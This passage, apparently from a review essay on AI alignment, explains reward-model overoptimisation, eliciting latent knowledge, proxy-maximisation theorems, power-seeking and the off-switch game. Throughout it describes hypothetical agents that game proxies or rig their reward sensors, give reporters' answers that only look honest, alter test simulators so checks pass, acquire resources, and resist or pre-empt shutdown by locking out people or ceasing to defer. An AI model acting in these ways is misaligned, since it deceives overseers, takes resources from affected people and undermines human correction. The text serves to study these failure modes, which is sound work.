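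*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar behaviour in training methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the explicit function does not solve the problem. In *APLOT* (2025), the gold scores of several reward models levelled off or fell once K passed 2, which corresponds to choosing among only about 19 answers. The paper's proposed reward model kept improving over the whole range tested.

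A small experiment on legal questions had a worse result. *Better Call Reward* (2026) compares a language model's answers to 320 test questions before and after the model was optimised against a proxy. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had got right before, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. A lay reader might well have thought the new answers were better.

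The obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this can help. Their mathematical model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people make M comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request, then the average gain over the original language model is at most

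$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contains no information about any others. No method can do better than finding the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of a set of normal draws grows very slowly with the size of the set. The formula also implies that K should grow only as fast as the logarithm of M. Optimising harder than that gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

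In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each request. The highest gold score they could reach rose roughly in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises that square root by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the score grows very slowly.

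Engineers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on the strange answers it has begun to reward. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the optimisation into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds an amount proportional to ln k to the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly reports that retraining slows the decline but helps less each time.

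An imperfect proxy does not always cause this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant amount. It gets every score wrong but still ranks all plans correctly, so searching harder does no harm. Errors matter when they favour particular plans, and a more thorough search can find such plans even when they are rarer.

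### A diamond, or something that looks like one

In these experiments the gold score is correct by definition, but people can be wrong, and more comparisons can't remove an error they all share. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on people's judgments of video clips, that learned to place itself so that it only appeared to be grasping a ball.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, turned this difficulty into a precise problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned model predicts what the camera will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions it expects to score highest. Some actions may protect the diamond,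 but others may replace it with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model of the room and reports where it is. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and reports that.

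| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, where both reporters give the same answers and so get the same score. The data therefore does not favour the direct translator, which is the reporter the designers want. Any labelling mistake favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not.

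The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the details of the predictor's calculations, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of them. The Center's *ELK prize results* describe how this could fail. A human simulator could use those details as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary just as much without being any more honest.

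*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this situation. It calls an answer honest if the answer reports what is most probable according to the agent's own model. The first theorem says that if evaluators make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible on the training objective, under any change to its environment, gives the evaluators' answers instead of honest ones. The second says that if evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour any of the agents that perform equally well in training may produce a dishonest one.

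The second theorem shows only that this may happen, and gives no estimate of how often. It applies only to methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the network's internal workings. The proofs set aside the problem of ontology identification by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so even a shared ontology would not guarantee honest answers.

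### How far a concept can stretch

Some researchers doubted that any automatic method could solve the Center's problem. In a reply to its report, they defined an automated ontology identifier as a method that takes a set of easy cases, correctly labelled by people, and produces a reporter. The reporter must never output "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it must output "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set.

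A method that met these modest-sounding demands could be used repeatedly. Any "yes" it gives on a new case is certain to be correct, so the researchers can add that case to the easy set, train again and get at least one more "yes". If they can always find suitable predictors, the process stops only when it has answered every case correctly.

The researchers thought this was too good to be true, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people care about. Suppose a surgical robot could turn someone's dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. To tell how far to extend "healthy" and "diamond", a system would have to know why people want dogs and diamonds, and the easy cases don't contain that information.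 The researchers presented this as a search for an impossibility proof and said they had not found one.

Readers replied that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. If a plan would grind the diamond to dust, the reporter could label the case ambiguous, and the planner could choose a plan that leaves the diamond plainly intact. One reader noticed that the argument moved from questions with objective answers to questions without them. The researchers answered that a reporter needs information about what people value even to recognise where a concept stops applying.

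For diamonds, the readers have the stronger argument. A planner needs only some plans that clearly work, and there are many cases in which the diamond is definitely in the vault although no person could tell from the video. The dog is harder because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to ask about food, would see a healthy animal and would label the case "yes" without hesitation. Nothing would mark the case as ambiguous, so a reporter could not set it aside on those grounds.

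### Asking in plain English

The author of the coffee post doubted that teaching a machine English would help, since someone would first have to write a function that rewards it for interpreting requests correctly. Language models have since acquired a good grasp of ordinary concepts from text, without anyone writing such a function. A programmer can now ask one whether a person standing beside a spilled cup "has coffee" and expect a sensible answer. That suggests a utility function of the form

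$$U(z) = M_\theta\big(\text{“How good is this outcome?”},\ D(z)\big)$$

Here z is a state of the agent's world model, D is a program that describes z in words, and $M_\theta$ is a language model that outputs a number. The code is short, and a computer can evaluate it for any outcome that D can describe.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that progress of this kind should change the minds of Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). In his reading, they had earlier argued that one important part of the alignment problem was finding a function that could give the value of any outcome, and that human values were too complex for anyone to write it down. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that year, seemed to follow instructions and act within moral limits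 fairly well. Barnett thought it could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person.

Barnett's point was that people could now get answers about human values out of an AI. He said he was not accusing the institute of expecting AI to misunderstand those values. An AI might understand them perfectly, he explained, and still be useless as a measure of them, because it might lie or say nothing. One reader said that in 2007, people who worried about AI expected that only a superintelligence could turn human values into a usable form, and that by then it would be too late to use them. By 2023, the reader said, a much weaker system could do a fair part of the job.

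Yudkowsky and others replied that representing a goal is different from pursuing it. An AI needs an accurate idea of what people want in order to predict what they will say and do, and it needs one just as much to deceive them. In their view, the hard part had always been making the AI act on that idea. Other critics accepted that GPT-4's judgement was good enough for everyday questions but expected it to fail under a powerful optimiser, which would need the goal specified much more exactly.

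The first reply doesn't directly answer Barnett's argument. If engineers connect $M_\theta$ to a separate planner, as in the formula above, $M_\theta$ only has to give good answers and doesn't need goals of its own. The reply is stronger against the way developers build most AI agents, by training a single network that both understands the request and chooses the actions. For this case, Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals call for the same behaviour everywhere in training, a method that looks only at performance may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Richens and Everitt's theorem that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its environment works doesn't help here, because it takes the agent's goal as given.

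The critics' second point now has some experimental support. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes language models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the training score and a separate measure of quality improved together at first. The measure of quality peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and was lower after 600, while the training score kept rising to 72 per cent. Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an altered prompt that raised a system's score for the quality of its reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The score rose only because the system had picked up the right vocabulary, and it was no more precise at finding defects, which was its task.

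D, which has to turn the agent's model of the world into words, is another weak point in the formula. If D describes what the cameras will show, $M_\theta$ will give the highest score to a vault that contains a perfect fake. If D is a learned reporter, its designers have to ensure that it is the direct translator rather than the human simulator. Even a language model that judged every description perfectly would not solve that problem.

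Barnett was nevertheless right that something important had changed. The coffee post found no way to begin writing even a foolish function about coffee, and a programmer can now write a usable one in an afternoon. The programmer still can't prove what the function measures. Mathematicians might prove that a certain agent maximises $M_\theta$, but no theorem shows that a high value of $M_\theta$ means that someone has coffee. The only evidence for that comes from cases that people have checked. In chess, +1 means a win in every position that a search could ever reach, so a designer can safely add as much search as the hardware allows. With a learned measure, every increase in search brings in outcomes less like the ones people have checked.

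## What happens when a strong maximiser is given the function

The designers of a learned measure have to worry that a thorough search will find its errors. But even if a function has no errors, and still counts diamonds correctly after the agent learns new physics, an agent that maximises it can do enormous harm. People also care about other things, and many of those things need the same land, energy and materials.

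### Trading away what the function leaves out

Suppose an agent controls 100 units of land and can put either a diamond plant or a farm on each. If d is the number of plants and f the number of farms, then d + f = 100. The agent's utility function is simply d. People need food as well as the income from diamonds, and their welfare is

$$W = \sqrt{d \cdot f}$$

| Plants (d) | Farms (f) | Agent's score | Welfare |
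|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An agent that starts with 10 plants improves people's lives until it reaches 50. Over the next 40 conversions it undoes the whole improvement, and once it has converted the last farm, nobody has anything to eat. Each conversion raises its score by 1, so it has the same reason to convert the last farm as the first. A weaker agent capable of only 40 conversions would have been a great success. Its designers would have seen welfare and the score rise together, and might reasonably have expected a stronger version to do better.

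Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes a general statement of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, Russell wrote, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." In the land example, n is 2, k is 1, and the extreme value is no farms.

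Russell wrote "often", and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which it always happens. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and a person cares about all of them. A robot maximises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the person wants and depends on only J of the attributes. They assume that:

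1. The person's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises and the rest stay the same.
2. The attributes draw on a common budget. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous cost that rises with every attribute.
3. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, $b_i$.
4. The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes.
5. The robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as the budget allows.

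Their first theorem is that if the world settles down under these conditions, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest value. Suppose instead that one farm remained. The robot could still raise its score by closing the farm and spending the savings on part of another diamond plant, so it would not have finished maximising.

The theorem holds whichever attributes the designer leaves out. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each possible proxy includes two of the four. Maximising any of these proxies eventually leaves total utility lower than it was at the start.

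The minimum value of an omitted attribute might be tolerable. A second theorem gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The condition, called compactness, roughly means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either beyond the available resources or below any level of utility they choose. If it holds, then for every proxy of the kind described and every level of utility u, the robot leaves the person below u, provided that the lowest value of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee.

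Neth has two objections to this theorem as an account of real harm. The first is that the guarantee depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall, and in practice it may not fall far. In his example, true utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can go below zero, and together they must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. For someone who started at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to about 4.25, but for someone who started at (2, 2), it rises slightly from 4.

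The compactness condition also excludes any utility function with a floor. Welfare in the land example can't go below zero, so the second theorem doesn't apply to it, although losing every farm is plainly a disaster. Neth therefore proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one.

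Maximising the proxy can't produce the best result under Minimal Balance, and under Actual Balance it eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The land example meets both conditions from any starting point that has some plants and some farms. Someone at (2, 2) in the other example meets only Minimal Balance, which is why they still end up better off.

Neither condition always holds. If welfare were 2d + f, covering all the land with diamond plants would also be best for people, and Neth gives a similar case in which maximising the proxy does no harm. He also notes that these results concern the long run and do not show how soon the damage begins. They also assume that the robot has enough control to drive the omitted attributes to their minimum, which other people or events outside its control may prevent.

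### Resources and self-preservation

The agent in the land example already controlled the farms. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable agent would also have reason to acquire resources it did not yet control, protect itself and keep its goal unchanged. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve another goal. A diamond maximiser would protect itself because it predicts there will be fewer diamonds if someone destroys it.

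In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved theorems for the part of this argument about resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. Its actions change the region and may use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and it chooses the plan with the highest sum.

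An agent's indifference to a region does not protect the people who live there. Suppose every state of the region has the same utility to the agent. If the agent can extract resources there without any permanent loss, and those resources make possible a plan worth more than any plan that takes nothing from the region, then every optimal plan extracts something from it.

Including the region in the utility function may not protect them either. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. The same conclusion holds whenever the plan that uses the extra resources achieves more than u + Δu in the other regions.

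Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose the universe has a diamond region containing the bits 0, 0, 0 and a farm region containing 1, 0, 1. Each 1 in the diamond region adds 1 to the agent's utility, and the agent values nothing in the farm region.

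If the agent leaves the farm alone, it can burn one of its own diamond bits to switch another to 1, for a total of 1. If it burns all three farm bits, it can switch all three diamond bits to 1, for a total of 3. Now suppose that each 1 in the farm is worth a quarter of a point. Leaving the farm alone gives a total of 1.5. Burning only the farm's worthless 0 and one diamond bit lets the agent switch the other two diamond bits to 1, for a total of 2.5. Burning the whole farm still gives 3, so the agent does that even though it values the farm.

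Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer several reassuring arguments. In the model, an agent trades only while trade brings in more than taking resources by force, which answers the suggestion that powerful machines would trade with people. A maximiser can also use the energy in space and the Earth's resources together, which answers the suggestion that machines would ignore the Earth because there is so much energy in space. Anyone claiming that it would leave the Earth alone would have to show that the Earth's resources are worth less than the resources needed to collect them. A square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy.

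This simple model assumes an agent that knows the consequences of its actions and can find the best plan, so its predictions apply to a real program only if that program could work out such a plan. The agent also stands outside its universe, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a workaround that they admit is makeshift. If a region enters a certain state, none of the agent's actions have any effect from then on.

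The bit universe uses one particular goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what most goals have in common. They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it in an environment where the agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function R gives each state s a number. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the highest total reward an agent starting at s can expect, where the discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state is then

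$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The formula averages over many possible reward functions. It subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

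A small example shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in one of four lasting states. In one of them, someone has switched it off, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Only 6 of those give being off the highest reward, so in the other 18 the best policy is to stay on. If a running agent could reach a thousand lasting states, being off would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

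Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind. If one action leaves an agent with a copy of the options that another would leave, plus some extra ones, most reward functions favour the first action. The theorems depend on the structure of the environment and do not assume that machines have anything like a human desire for control. Many environments in which someone can switch off the agent have the required structure.

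"Most" here means most possible reward functions, and engineers don't pick them at random. A designer could give the highest reward to being off, and the optimal agent would then switch itself off. The theorems also concern optimal policies, whereas training produces imperfect ones. Turner and colleagues left that gap to later work, and a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Finally, keeping options open is much less than taking over the world, and an agent that stays on in the four-state example need not harm anyone.

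In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this last gap is the argument's main weakness. Power may help an agent achieve many different goals, but it does not follow that the agent will seek power, let alone so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one must show that the machine would lack such scruples or readily abandon them.

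This objection is strong against predictions about AI in general, but weaker when applied to an agent that maximises d, because that agent has no other values to hold it back. In the terms of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, Thorstad expects Δu to be large for the places where people live, which the theorem doesn't rule out. So the disagreement is about what kind of agent people will build.

Thorstad expects advanced systems to understand much more of what people want than a bare instruction tells them. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange suggests that developers will not have to give a machine its goal in such a bare form. It is weaker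 evidence of how a model would act, because GPT-4o only had to answer a question, not choose between plans.

### A goal with a limit

Thorstad describes two ways an agent's values could be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. The agent might give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss. Suppose an agent gives a value of 1,000 to leaving the farms alone and 1 to each diamond. It will leave the farms alone until it finds a way to use the land to make 1,001 diamonds.

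A natural response is to limit the goal. If the designers want only ten diamonds, they can write

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if there are at least ten diamonds at the end of the year} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The eleventh diamond adds nothing to this function, so it might seem that the agent would make ten and stop. But a maximiser ranks its actions by expected utility, which in this case is just a probability:

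$$EU(a) = P(\text{at least ten diamonds} \mid a)$$

Suppose each diamond has a 10 per cent chance of going missing during the year, independently of the others. If the agent makes ten, the chance that all ten survive is 35 per cent. With 14, the chance that at least ten survive is 99.1 per cent, and with 17 it is 99.99 per cent. Going from 14 to 17 therefore cuts the chance of failure from about one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand. The agent will make the extra diamonds, since the function has no penalty for making more, and an eighteenth would reduce the chance of failure further.

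A few spare diamonds would do no harm, but a maximiser will also try to reduce risks that spares can't. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will switch off the machine and take everything it has made. Its chance of success then can't exceed 0.999, however many diamonds it makes. To reach 0.9999, it has to deal with the people who might interfere, perhaps by hiding the diamonds or locking the doors. It may also build better instruments to check its count. A maximiser takes any step that raises its chance of success, even though each of these steps adds less than the one before.

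One advantage of the limit is that a small penalty can now outweigh further effort. Suppose each diamond needs one unit of land and the designers subtract 0.0001 from the utility for each unit. The seventeenth diamond raises the chance of success by about 0.0004 and is worth making, but the eighteenth adds only about 0.00008, so the agent stops at 17. If utility rose by 1 for every diamond without limit, a penalty of 0.0001 would make no difference. But the penalty covers only land, so it gives the agent no reason not to lock the doors. Designers who could list every side effect worth penalising would not have omitted values from the function in the first place.

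Another option is to change how the agent chooses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a 1956 proposal by the economist Herbert Simon for agents that "satisfice", meaning they carry out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, such an agent could make 14 diamonds and stop, but it could equally well choose an extreme plan that also passes. They observe that building another powerful agent to do the job is one reliable way to pass the threshold.

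### Goals and actions compared

According to the 2012 argument, a maximiser becomes dangerous when someone gives it a utility function that refers to real objects. Comparing four systems separates what the goal is about from what the system can do.

| | Confined actions | Open actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal goal** | A chess engine that can only output a legal move | A program that looks for a mathematical proof and can acquire computers |
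| **Goal about the world** | A route planner that displays a route | A diamond maker that can acquire land and build plants |

A chess engine's utility function omits everything people care about except chess. This does no harm, because the engine can only choose from a few dozen legal moves, and none of them affects those other things. A faster computer would find a better move, but only from the same list. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, harm occurs because the included and omitted attributes depend on the same limited resources, and no chess move uses those resources.

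The proof-seeker has an equally formal goal. A short program can check each step of a proof, so the machine's designers can define success exactly without working out how symbols refer to things. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into computers to speed up its search.

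The land example works in the same way if computer centres take the place of diamond plants. Suppose each centre has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a proof within the year. With c centres, the chance of success is

$$P = 1 - 0.99^{\,c}$$

Fifty centres give a 39 per cent chance and a hundred give 63 per cent. The maximiser uses all the land, leaving none for farms, although its utility function has nothing to do with land, food or people.

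A defender of the 2012 argument could correctly reply that this goal is not purely formal. No action can change whether a proof exists, so a machine whose goal depended only on that would have no reason to do anything. The proof-seeker's goal is for a proof to appear in its memory, which is a physical object. But this reply makes the argument much weaker. If a goal about the contents of a computer's memory counts as a goal about the real world, then programmers already know how to write some real-world goals, and at least one of them is dangerous when given to a strong enough maximiser.

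The route planner shows that a goal about the world can be fairly safe. Its score refers to real roads and journey times, and a badly designed score can do harm. If the score omits noise, for example, the planner may send heavy traffic past a school. But the planner can only choose routes, and people who notice the traffic can change the settings. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe powerful tools with a limited range of action as one possible aim for AI research, alongside agents that maximise a goal.

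A system's confinement can depend on more than its output. Armstrong's examples of tools are programs that predict how people will react to a recommendation and choose the recommendation accordingly. If a route planner did this, its actions would include everything it could persuade people to do. A chess engine that could rent more computers to extend its search would also have open actions, even if its utility function were unchanged. Everitt and Hutter's chess agent likewise had a goal about chess but could act outside the game, and it rigged its own reward sensor.

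In this comparison, changing the actions from confined to open makes much more difference than changing the subject of the goal. The subject still matters somewhat, because the proof-seeker might need no more land once it has found its proof, except to protect the result, whereas the diamond maker can always use more. A designer who wants a machine to act in the world usually also wants it to achieve something there, so real-world goals and open actions tend to occur together. That may be why the goal is the source of the danger in the 2012 argument.

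### When the function misfires

So far this section has assumed that the function measures what its designers intended. The earlier failures of sensor data, ontologies and learned measures suggest that it often won't. The machine's behaviour would then depend on how the function is wrong, though some people find such errors reassuring because they think a machine with a faulty definition of diamond can't turn the world into diamond.

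The maximiser could be harmless. If the description of a diamond matches nothing in its world model, every outcome may get the same score. No plan is then better than any other, so the agent has no reason to collect resources or resist shutdown. The program may also crash if it needs a number and receives none.

However, this kind of failure leaves an agent without a goal only if it is complete. The agent that gave every quantum universe the same value still had a goal, which was to make diamonds in a classical universe it barely believed in.

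A function that has come to depend on a number in the agent's own memory can also be dangerous. The agent can reach the goal's limit by setting the number to its maximum, but, as with the goal of ten diamonds, it still has a reason to guard against people who might reset the number.

Millidge hoped that an agent exploiting the errors of a learned function would behave incoherently. This is plausible if the errors keep changing, since an agent that wanted glass on Monday and staples on Tuesday would abandon most of its projects. But if an error stays the same, the objection from Millidge's reader applies, and the agent can pursue it coherently. Suppose the function mistakenly counts glass instead of diamonds. The agent covers all 100 units of land with glassworks, and the farms disappear as before.

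*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that maximising an arbitrary function is usually catastrophic if the agent is capable enough. The paper compares two robots, each with a camera. One acts on the outputs of an untrained neural network, so it moves more or less at random, falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and uses an untrained network as its reward function, which gives an arbitrary score to every possible camera image. It does everything it can to produce the highest-scoring images, and the world that produces them may look nothing like ours.

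The random robot is safe because it lacks the competence to do serious damage. A program that made random changes to an electricity grid's software would be safe for the same reason, since engineers would almost certainly reject the changes. A capable program that maximised a measure based on outages and simulated tests might relax the safety thresholds, because most outages happen when protective systems shut down equipment. It might then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed.

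Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. Write r* for the true preferences and r̂ for the objective the agent maximises. Both give a score to each outcome. The information I that r̂ contains about r*, measured in bits, satisfies

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

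V† is the lowest average result that counts as safe. V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the true score when the agent maximises the best objective that contains no information about people's preferences. D measures how much two biased coins differ when their chances of heads are the two numbers shown. It is large when safe results are far better than the results of maximising an uninformed objective. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent can bring it about in whatever world it finds itself in, and p is the highest of these chances. A small p makes the limit large because the objective has to identify many good outcomes to include one that the agent can achieve.

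Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and a safe objective must contain at least 4 million bits about what people want. A person who says which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons, or some other source of information. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 in their experiments. For the grid program, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

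These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The theorem treats the true scores of different outcomes as independent, so knowing that one outcome is good provides no information about any other. People's preferences are much more regular. For example, a world with one more grain of sand on a beach is almost exactly as good as the original. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that have the same score, and argue that p may still be tiny for each group.

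That is not necessarily true of very broad groups. If the outcomes in which people are safe and well fed formed a single group, a capable agent could probably reach some member of it in almost any world. With p close to 1, the limit in the example would fall from 4 million bits to about 4. The theorem would then not be an obstacle, although it would not provide a way to describe the group. The theorem also applies only to an objective that stays fixed once the agent has started learning about its environment.

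A regular world makes it easier to write a good objective, but it does not improve a function that has gone wrong at random, because such a function contains no information about people's preferences. The strongest argument that an agent with this function would be harmless is that it may be unable to carry out its plans, and that argument weakens as its planning improves.

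## Designs that do not maximise a fixed real-world quantity

A designer who can't write a correct utility function may still be able to build a machine that does less damage with an incorrect one, or that has no fixed function. Researchers have proposed several such machines. Each needs someone to supply information about the real world, but this is often easier than defining diamond.

### Leaving the objective uncertain

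In an assistance game, a person and a robot share the person's utility function. The robot tries to maximise it without knowing what it is, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a very small game of this kind. A robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either switches it off or lets it go ahead.

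Suppose the plan is to replace a farm with a diamond plant. The robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the plan being worth 10 and 0.3 to its being worth −20. If the person knows which is true and decides accordingly, the three options are worth

$$EU(\text{act}) = 0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$$

$$EU(\text{off}) = 0 \qquad\qquad EU(\text{wait}) = 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

The robot therefore waits. It has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person will use the switch only when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides rationally, and is strictly better if the robot is also unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

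The result depends on the person's decision carrying information. A robot that treated the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, would gain nothing by waiting. Real people fall somewhere between perfect judges and lightning. If p is the probability that the plan is good and e is the chance that the person decides wrongly, then

$$EU(\text{wait}) = (1-e)\,10p \;-\; e\,20(1-p)$$

The last column of the table gives the error rate above which the robot does better to act without asking.

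| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which the robot still waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of the objective defers only to someone who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

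Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the uncertainty runs out

The table also shows that the robot may stop asking as it learns. Suppose the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 that its plan for the first farm is good. It asks, and the person's approval multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which raises the probability to about 0.978. If the plan for the next farm is identical, the robot would now wait only if the person were wrong at most 4.3 per cent of the time, so it acts without asking.

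If the person tried to stop the robot, that would also count as evidence and bring the probability back down to 0.7. But the plan would still have an expected value of 1, against 0 for being switched off, so the robot would prefer to continue.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised an objection to the work of Russell's group at Berkeley, which it called "fully updated deference": once the robot has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if that function were the average of all the candidates. They acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch, study the question and then decide for itself.

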